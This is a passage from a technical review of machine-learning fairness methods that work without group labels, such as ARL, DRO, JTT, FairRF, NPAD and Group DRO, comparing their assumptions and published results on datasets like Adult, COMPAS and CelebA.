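The shift moves each group toward the overall rate. A large group hardly moves because it mostly determines that rate, while a small group can move a long way.

| Size of the group with more true cases | Shift in log-odds | Rise in missed cases (points) |
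|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | −0.26 | 6.1 |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 |

For a minority with fewer cases than the majority, the rate of missed cases instead fell by 11.2 points. Reweighting harmed the higher-rate minority with all six types of model, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With decision trees, it widened the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases from 0.3 to 4.3 points and reversed its direction.

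Moturu and colleagues tested a method that, like ARL, never receives the groups. On Adult, their weights raised overall accuracy by 0.3 points and narrowed most gaps between groups. The share of high earners that the model identified had been 5.2 points lower for women than for men, and this gap shrank to 2.5 points. But for the 94 American Indians in the test set, the same measure went from 3 points above the figure for White people to 11 points below it. That drop may be chance, because if the group had a dozen high earners, 14 points would be fewer than two people. The results for the 968 Black people in the test set are a more reliable sign of a trade-off. Most of their gaps with White people narrowed, but predictions of high income had already been correct less often for them, and that gap widened from 4.7 to 8.1 points.

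A lender without group labels can still find out what kinds of applicants get worse predictions when ARL improves them for others. It can compute each held-out person's loss under ERM and under ARL, then fit a small decision tree that predicts the change from the features and label. If losses rise mainly for renters under 30, for example, the lender knows to include them in an audit sample.

### Why a better worst group can leave a wider gap

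Max-min fairness places no limit on how much the better-off groups gain. If the worst group's AUC rises by one point and the best group's by three, the objective improves and the gap widens by two.

Lahoti and colleagues' results on Adult follow this pattern. ARL opened a gap between women and men and widened the spread of average AUCs across the four groups from 3.9 to 6.1 points, even though no group's average fell.

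MinDiff, which penalizes differences between groups, had the opposite result on the same data. It kept the gap in false positive rates between men and women to at most 5 points on all three datasets, but on Adult it lowered the worst-off group's AUC by about 3 points. A developer who needs a small gap, for instance because the model allocates a limited number of loans, should therefore measure the gap at the cut-off the lender will use.

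## Choosing a method that rests on a different assumption

If an audit shows that ARL's assumption fails, a developer can switch to a method that makes a different assumption about the hidden groups. The alternatives below start with the one that needs the least information and end with methods that need sensitive attributes for at least some people.

### Assuming only a minimum group size

DRO requires one number, α, the smallest share of the population a group can make up and still be protected. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) applies DRO to services that people can stop using. ERM favors the majority, so people in a badly served minority leave. The next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the model gets worse for those who stay.

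The ratio *r*ₛ from the earlier identity shows why a minimum size is enough. A probability of membership cannot exceed 1, so *r*ₛ cannot exceed 1/*P*(*S* = *s*). For any group with a share of at least α, it lies between 0 and 1/α, and its average is 1. Therefore

$$L_s(h) = E[r_s\,\ell] \;\le\; \max_{0\le r\le 1/\alpha,\ E[r]=1} E[r\,\ell]$$

The right-hand side is the average loss over the fraction α of people with the highest losses. DRO minimizes this upper bound, which holds even for groups unrelated to the features or labels.

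The ceiling can be far above any real group's loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the model's error rate *e* is below α, the worst-off share contains every error. Its error rate is then *e*/α, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing *e*. In the lender example with α at 10 percent, the ceiling is 20 percent for a cut-off of 5 and 100 percent for a cut-off of 4, although each group's actual error rate at 4 is 10 percent. DRO would choose 5, as ERM does, and leave group B with an error rate of 20 percent. With cross-entropy the two methods differ, because DRO will raise many low losses to reduce a few high ones.

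In the version that Hashimoto and colleagues train, a threshold η takes the place of α:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ \ell_i - \eta)^2$$

People with losses below η have no influence on the model, and the influence of everyone else grows with the amount by which their loss exceeds η. This is why DRO gives outliers so much weight. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people belong to a disadvantaged group and have a loss of 0.7. Another 20 people outside the group have wrong labels and a loss of 3.0, and everyone else has a loss of 0.2. With η at 0.5, the group's combined influence is 100 × 0.2 = 20, while the mislabeled people have a combined influence of 20 × 2.5 = 50, or 71 percent of the total. Lowering α to protect smaller groups makes this worse. With α at 2 percent, the worst-off share would be exactly the 20 mislabeled people.

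Unlike ARL's linear adversary, DRO can focus on mislabeled examples that share no pattern of features and labels, because it treats any set of people, however scattered, as a possible group.

### DRO's scores in the 2020 comparison

Lahoti and colleagues tuned DRO in two ways, using the original paper's procedure and using overall AUC. Each cell lists the AUC for everyone, the worst-off group, and the smallest group, in that order.

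| Dataset | ERM | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned by overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 / 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.874 / 0.843 / 0.891 | 0.899 / 0.869 / 0.933 |
| LSAC | 0.813 / 0.790 / 0.824 | 0.662 / 0.638 / 0.677 | 0.709 / 0.683 / 0.729 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 / 0.674 / 0.774 | 0.619 / 0.572 / 0.593 | 0.699 / 0.616 / 0.704 |

ARL beat both versions on every measure. Lahoti and colleagues believe that on COMPAS, DRO was treating noisy outliers as high-loss examples.

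This DRO baseline is questionable. DRO approaches ERM as α approaches 1, so tuning for overall AUC should find a setting at least about as good as ERM. On LSAC, however, the tuned version's overall AUC was 10 points below ERM's. The search may not have included values of α close enough to 1, or the training may have gone wrong in some other way. Unlucky random starts do not explain the gap, at least for the original tuning, where the AUC for White students had a standard deviation of only 0.0003, compared with 0.0027 under ERM. By contrast, *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports DRO accuracy within 2 points of ARL's on COMPAS, a newer version of Adult and CelebA.

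The result on Adult matters more for ARL's assumption because DRO achieved most of ARL's largest published gain without an adversary or a search for identifiable regions. Tuned by overall AUC, DRO raised Black women's AUC by 5.8 points, compared with 6.7 for ARL. However, DRO lowered white men's AUC by one point (0.879 to 0.869), which ARL did not.

### Blind Pareto Fairness

Martinez and colleagues proposed Blind Pareto Fairness in 2021. As *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) describes it, the method minimizes the worst-case loss over all groups above a minimum size and requires the model to be Pareto efficient. A model is Pareto efficient if no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) defines the same goal for known groups, which is to find the Pareto-efficient model with the lowest worst-group loss.

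Suppose that no model can reduce the loss of the worst-off tenth below 0.69, and that two models reach this limit. One gives everyone else a loss of 0.10, and the other gives them 0.60. DRO ranks the two equally because their worst-case loss is the same, but requiring Pareto efficiency rules out the second.

A model that minimizes a weighted average loss is Pareto efficient if every group has some weight. ARL keeps half of the weight fixed, so it offers similar protection. But Pareto efficiency does not solve the problem of outliers, because a set of mislabeled people still counts as a possible group if it exceeds the minimum size.

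### Assuming that a first model's mistakes mark the group

Just Train Twice (JTT), which upweights the examples that a briefly trained first model got wrong, assumes that the disadvantaged group is heavily overrepresented among those mistakes. The group's share of the mistakes is

$$P(S=s)\times\frac{\text{group's error rate}}{\text{overall error rate}}$$

If a group makes up 10 percent of the population and has a 30 percent error rate, while everyone else has a 10 percent error rate, the group accounts for 25 percent of the mistakes. Weighting each mistake 20 times as heavily as a correct prediction raises the group's share of the total weight from 10 to about 20 percent. No weight can raise it above 25 percent.

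JTT does not need an adversary that can describe the group, but it has no protection against isolated wrong labels. It fixes its list of mistakes after training the first model, so the result depends on when that training stops, as the UrbanCars experiments showed. Liu and colleagues add that extending JTT to continuous outcomes requires choices the original method does not specify, such as how large an error must be to count as a mistake.

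Learning from Failure trains two networks together. One exaggerates the bias in the data, and the other concentrates on examples that go against that bias. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* tested the method on face photographs from the LFWA collection, predicting whether a person has a big nose. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy from 77.4 to 80.4 percent and narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups from 10.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The gap between men and women widened slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the first network's mistakes indicated age better than sex.

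*Grad2Fair* applies the same idea to graph data, where links connect similar people. It trains a first model on the examples the model is most confident about, which makes it rely more on easy patterns. It then upweights the people this model misclassifies, especially those with large gradients. On credit card default data, the gap in positive predictions between age groups fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8 to 75.0 percent. Upweighting everyone by gradient, not just the misclassified, brought no consistent improvement, which supports the idea that the useful information is in the mistakes.

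The result is less certain than it looks because the 4.7-point gap has a standard deviation of 4.6 over five runs. The published figure also leaves out the first stage because the method worked better on these data without it. In addition, the search for settings tried 520 combinations of *Grad2Fair*'s own parameters, compared with 25 for each rival method.

### Assuming that named features stand in for the attribute

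FairRF requires the developer to name features that are related to the missing attribute, such as zip code for race. It then trains the model to make accurate predictions that are only weakly correlated with those features. In outline, it minimizes

$$L(h) + \eta\sum_j \lambda_j\,\big|\mathrm{Corr}(x_j,\hat y)\big|$$

where the sum runs over the named features, λⱼ is the weight on feature *j*, and η here sets the strength of the penalty.

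Penalizing correlation between predictions and named features aims at parity rather than better performance for the worst-off group, and it can fail to reach parity. If a lender approves the same share of applicants in every neighborhood, approvals are uncorrelated with neighborhood, but the lender may still approve one race at a lower rate within each. And if a named feature legitimately predicts repayment, the penalty removes useful information along with the proxy.

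*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* chooses the stand-in features automatically. Its method, NPAD, works on photographs with many labeled attributes, such as hair color or the shape of the nose:

1. Train an ordinary model to predict the target attribute.
2. Measure how much its accuracy differs between people with and without each of the other attributes, leaving out sex and age.
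3. Select the attribute with the largest difference. For a second one, take the next largest that a chi-squared test finds independent of the first.
4. Combine the selected attributes with the target, so that "gray hair, big nose" and "gray hair, no big nose" become separate classes.
5. Retrain the network so that each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, then train a classifier for the target on top.

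The paper compares NPAD with ARL on LFWA, averaging over 38 attributes.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap by sex (points) | Accuracy gap by age (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 80.33% | 9.41 | 6.68 |
| NPAD | 84.50% | 7.35 | 5.03 |

The paper reports two measures of bias, but they contain the same information. One is the standard deviation of two groups' accuracies, which is half the gap between them. The other, a new metric called Overall Performance Equality, simplifies to the gap itself.

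NPAD's stated aim is to narrow gaps, which ARL does not try to do. But NPAD's overall accuracy is also 4 points higher, enough that the worse-off sex did better on average too. The comparison is still weak evidence about the two assumptions, because NPAD could retrain the last ten convolutional layers of the network, while ARL had to work with fixed embeddings from ordinary models. At least one of those models had learned almost nothing, since it predicted "no bangs" for all 6,880 test faces.

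The CelebA results do not show that NPAD works best when the selected attribute is closely related to sex, although it should. The table gives the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, with one selected attribute. Cramér's V measures how strongly that attribute is associated with sex, from 0 to 1.

| Target | Cramér's V | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, NPAD | Gap when training uses sex itself |
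|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 0.19 | 17.96 | 9.19 | 8.61 |
| Sideburns | 0.79 | 11.98 | 6.16 | 5.99 |
| Gray hair | 0.11 | 5.92 | 3.35 | 3.26 |

The gap fell by 43 to 49 percent in all three cases, although the association ranged from very weak to strong, and knowing sex itself added little. Part of the reduction may come simply from the model learning the task. A model that gives everyone the same answer has an accuracy gap whenever the attribute it predicts is more common in one sex, and even a mediocre model would close some of that gap. The ordinary models on CelebA may have given everyone the same answer, because Learning from Failure matched their accuracy in every group to the last digit. A control with the same training losses but no extra attributes left larger gaps than NPAD, so the extra attributes seem to contribute to the reduction.

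### Assuming that groups can be learned as a partition or a mixture

Cai and colleagues train a network to sort people into groups by their features, and each group has its own classifier. Without a penalty for uneven groups, the network tended to put most people in the same group.

On five datasets, a learned partition into two groups gave accuracy 0.6 to 3.5 points higher than a single shared classifier. Clustering the features with *k*-means and training a classifier for each cluster gave more than half of that gain on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, but almost none of it on bank marketing data. On a dataset about violent reoffending, clustering did slightly better than the learned partition.

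These gains may come from a more flexible model. The shared classifier was a logistic regression, while the learned partition combined two logistic regressions with a neural network. Since the partition depends only on the features, the whole system is a single function of *x*, and a flexible enough shared model could represent the same function. In the lender example, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so no partition by score can separate them.

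The method also tries to ensure only that each learned group as a whole benefits from having its own classifier. If accuracy rises by 5 points in a learned group of 500 people, it could still fall by 10 points for 50 of them who belong to a disadvantaged minority while rising by about 6.7 points for the other 450.

Liu and colleagues' robust mixture models need more information. Their neural version, ROME, has several expert networks that predict the outcome from nonsensitive features and a gating network that uses sensitive attributes to weight the experts for each person. Its training objective gives 95 percent of the weight to average loss and 5 percent to the loss of the worst-performing learned group. The method suits a developer who has the attributes but does not know which combinations of them matter. A credit card issuer that cannot collect race cannot supply the gating network's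 input, either in training or when a new applicant arrives.

The next table gives the squared error of the worst-off group. For ROME, it shows the better of two versions on each dataset. "Plain mixture" is a similar set of experts that is trained on average loss and also receives the sensitive attributes.

| Dataset | ARL | Plain mixture | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.8287 | 0.8233 | 0.8127 |
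| Crime in communities | 0.0300 | 0.0286 | 0.0271 |
| Census survey | 0.0053 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |

The plain mixture accounts for about a third of ROME's advantage over ARL on the law school data, half on the crime data and most of it on the census data. This part of the advantage cannot come from the robust training objective, so it more likely comes from the mixture structure and access to the attributes.

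Liu and colleagues' linear version can fail when the assumed groups don't match the data. In 100 simulations with four true groups, it reduced the worst group's squared error by 11 percent compared with a single regression. But on the real datasets, it sometimes failed to converge or learned nearly the same model for every group.

### Using attribute labels for some people

Sometimes a developer can obtain the sensitive attribute for part of the data. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that only 14 percent of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Among the methods they list for this situation, CGL and FairDSR train a classifier to predict the missing attributes and account for its confidence or uncertainty, and APOD uses active learning to choose whose attribute to ask for.

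All of these assume that the people with labels resemble those without, which may be false if some groups refuse to answer more often.

Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst known group, can also use partial labels. The developer estimates *P*(*S* = *s* | *x*, *y*) from the labeled sample and computes each group's loss over the whole dataset:

$$\hat L_s(h) = \frac{\sum_i \hat p_s(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \hat p_s(x_i,y_i)}$$

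Training then minimizes the largest of these estimates. By the earlier identity, each estimate is correct if the probabilities are correct, and those probabilities need to depend on the label as well as the features.

Rounding the probabilities would distort these estimates, as it did in Chen and colleagues' example of two neighborhoods. In the earlier audit of 500 applicants, group B made up 30 percent of applicants in the high-loss region and 8 percent of those outside it. Assigning each applicant to the likeliest group would leave group B empty. If the average loss is 0.40 in the region and 0.10 outside it, the weighted formula gives group B an average loss of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for all applicants.

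Unlike ARL, this approach targets the group that the developer cares about, even if other people have higher losses. Its main drawback is that it needs a labeled sample. With only 50 group members in that sample, the probabilities will be rough. The developer also needs a separate labeled sample to check the result.

### Comparisons that include ARL

Ni and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons of methods that don't use sensitive attributes. Each cell gives, in percent, accuracy, then the average gap between groups in true and false positive rates, then the gap in positive predictions. Groups are defined by race on COMPAS and New Adult and by gender on CelebA.

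| Method | COMPAS | New Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 65.3 / 23.0 / 25.4 | 85.4 / 11.8 / 13.1 | 78.9 / 17.5 / 19.5 |
| DRO | 64.9 / 23.1 / 25.3 | 85.2 / 11.6 / 12.2 | 77.1 / 17.2 / 19.0 |
| FairRF | 63.3 / 25.7 / 21.5 | 83.7 / 11.2 / 11.4 | not tested |
| Distillation | 63.5 / 21.3 / 19.5 | 84.6 / 10.3 / 10.6 | 80.9 / 11.4 / 15.3 |
| Reckoner | 64.9 / 17.5 / 20.7 | 85.4 / 5.8 / 9.8 | 79.5 / 11.6 / 13.9 |

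Distillation trains a second model on the first model's probabilities instead of the recorded labels. Reckoner, Ni and colleagues' method, assumes that a model is less biased where it is less confident. On COMPAS, they found racial gaps in error rates of at most 13 points among predictions with confidence below 0.6, and of 35 to 37 points among those above 0.8. Reckoner therefore blends a model that starts from high-confidence examples with one that starts from low-confidence examples. But on New Adult, a version without this blending had smaller gaps and slightly higher accuracy.

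ARL was among the most accurate methods on COMPAS and New Adult but left wide gaps between groups. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that methods like ARL may do poorly on measures of these gaps because they pursue a different goal. Their tables omit both ordinary training (ERM) and the performance of the worst-off group, so they don't show whether ARL had narrower gaps than ERM or helped the worst-off group, as it is meant to.

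No method wins consistently across the published comparisons. FairRF reduced one gap on COMPAS but had the widest gap on the other measure. Most papers that rank these methods also propose one of them, and the new method usually performs best. In the independent chest X-ray study, which proposed no new method for reweighting hidden groups, no method did significantly better than Balanced ERM on the worst-off group.

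### Why every method needs an assumption

Two populations can have identical features and labels but different hidden groups. A method that receives only features and labels must treat both populations the same way, even if their worst-off groups need opposite corrections.

In the lender's data, for example, 20 of the 200 applicants with scores between 3 and 5 repaid and 180 defaulted. ERM gives all 200 a 10 percent probability of repaying. For simplicity, suppose everyone else has a loss of zero. In one population, the hidden group is B, which consists of the 20 who repaid and 80 people with other scores. In the other, it is G, which consists of 100 of the 180 who defaulted. Under ERM, each hidden group has a higher average loss than the rest of its population.

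| Hidden group | Loss when the prediction is 10% | Loss when the prediction is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Raising the prediction to 50 percent, the equilibrium of ARL's game, greatly reduces group B's loss but makes group G's more than six times as high. Lowering it below 10 percent would reduce group G's loss and raise group B's. The recorded data don't show which group exists, so the choice has to be based on an assumption or on attribute labels.

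DRO does not require choosing between the two groups because it minimizes an upper bound on both groups' losses, but reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce either group's loss. The table below matches methods to the assumptions a developer has reason to believe.

| What the developer knows | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Features and labels partly reveal the group, and losses are highest where it is concentrated | ARL, alongside class-balanced ERM | The gain may come from class balancing alone |
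| No relevant group is below a known size, and the labels are reliable | DRO or Blind Pareto Fairness | A few outliers can dominate training |
| An ordinary model makes far more mistakes on the group than on others | JTT or a similar method | Many of the mistakes may be wrong labels or belong to other groups |
| Certain features are closely related to the attribute, and the gap itself is the harm | FairRF, or NPAD for images with labeled attributes | Lower accuracy, or parity only on the proxies |
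| Different kinds of people need different prediction rules, and features can tell them apart | A learned partition | The learned groups may not match any real one |
| The attributes are available, but the important combinations are unknown | ROME, or ARL with the attributes as adversary inputs | The law may forbid using the attributes |
| The attribute is known for a representative sample | Group DRO with estimated membership probabilities | The sample may be too small |
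| The attribute is known for everyone in training | Max-min training or Balanced ERM | Overfitting to the smallest groups |
| None of the above | Class-balanced ERM, while collecting an audit sample | Hidden harm continues until the audit |
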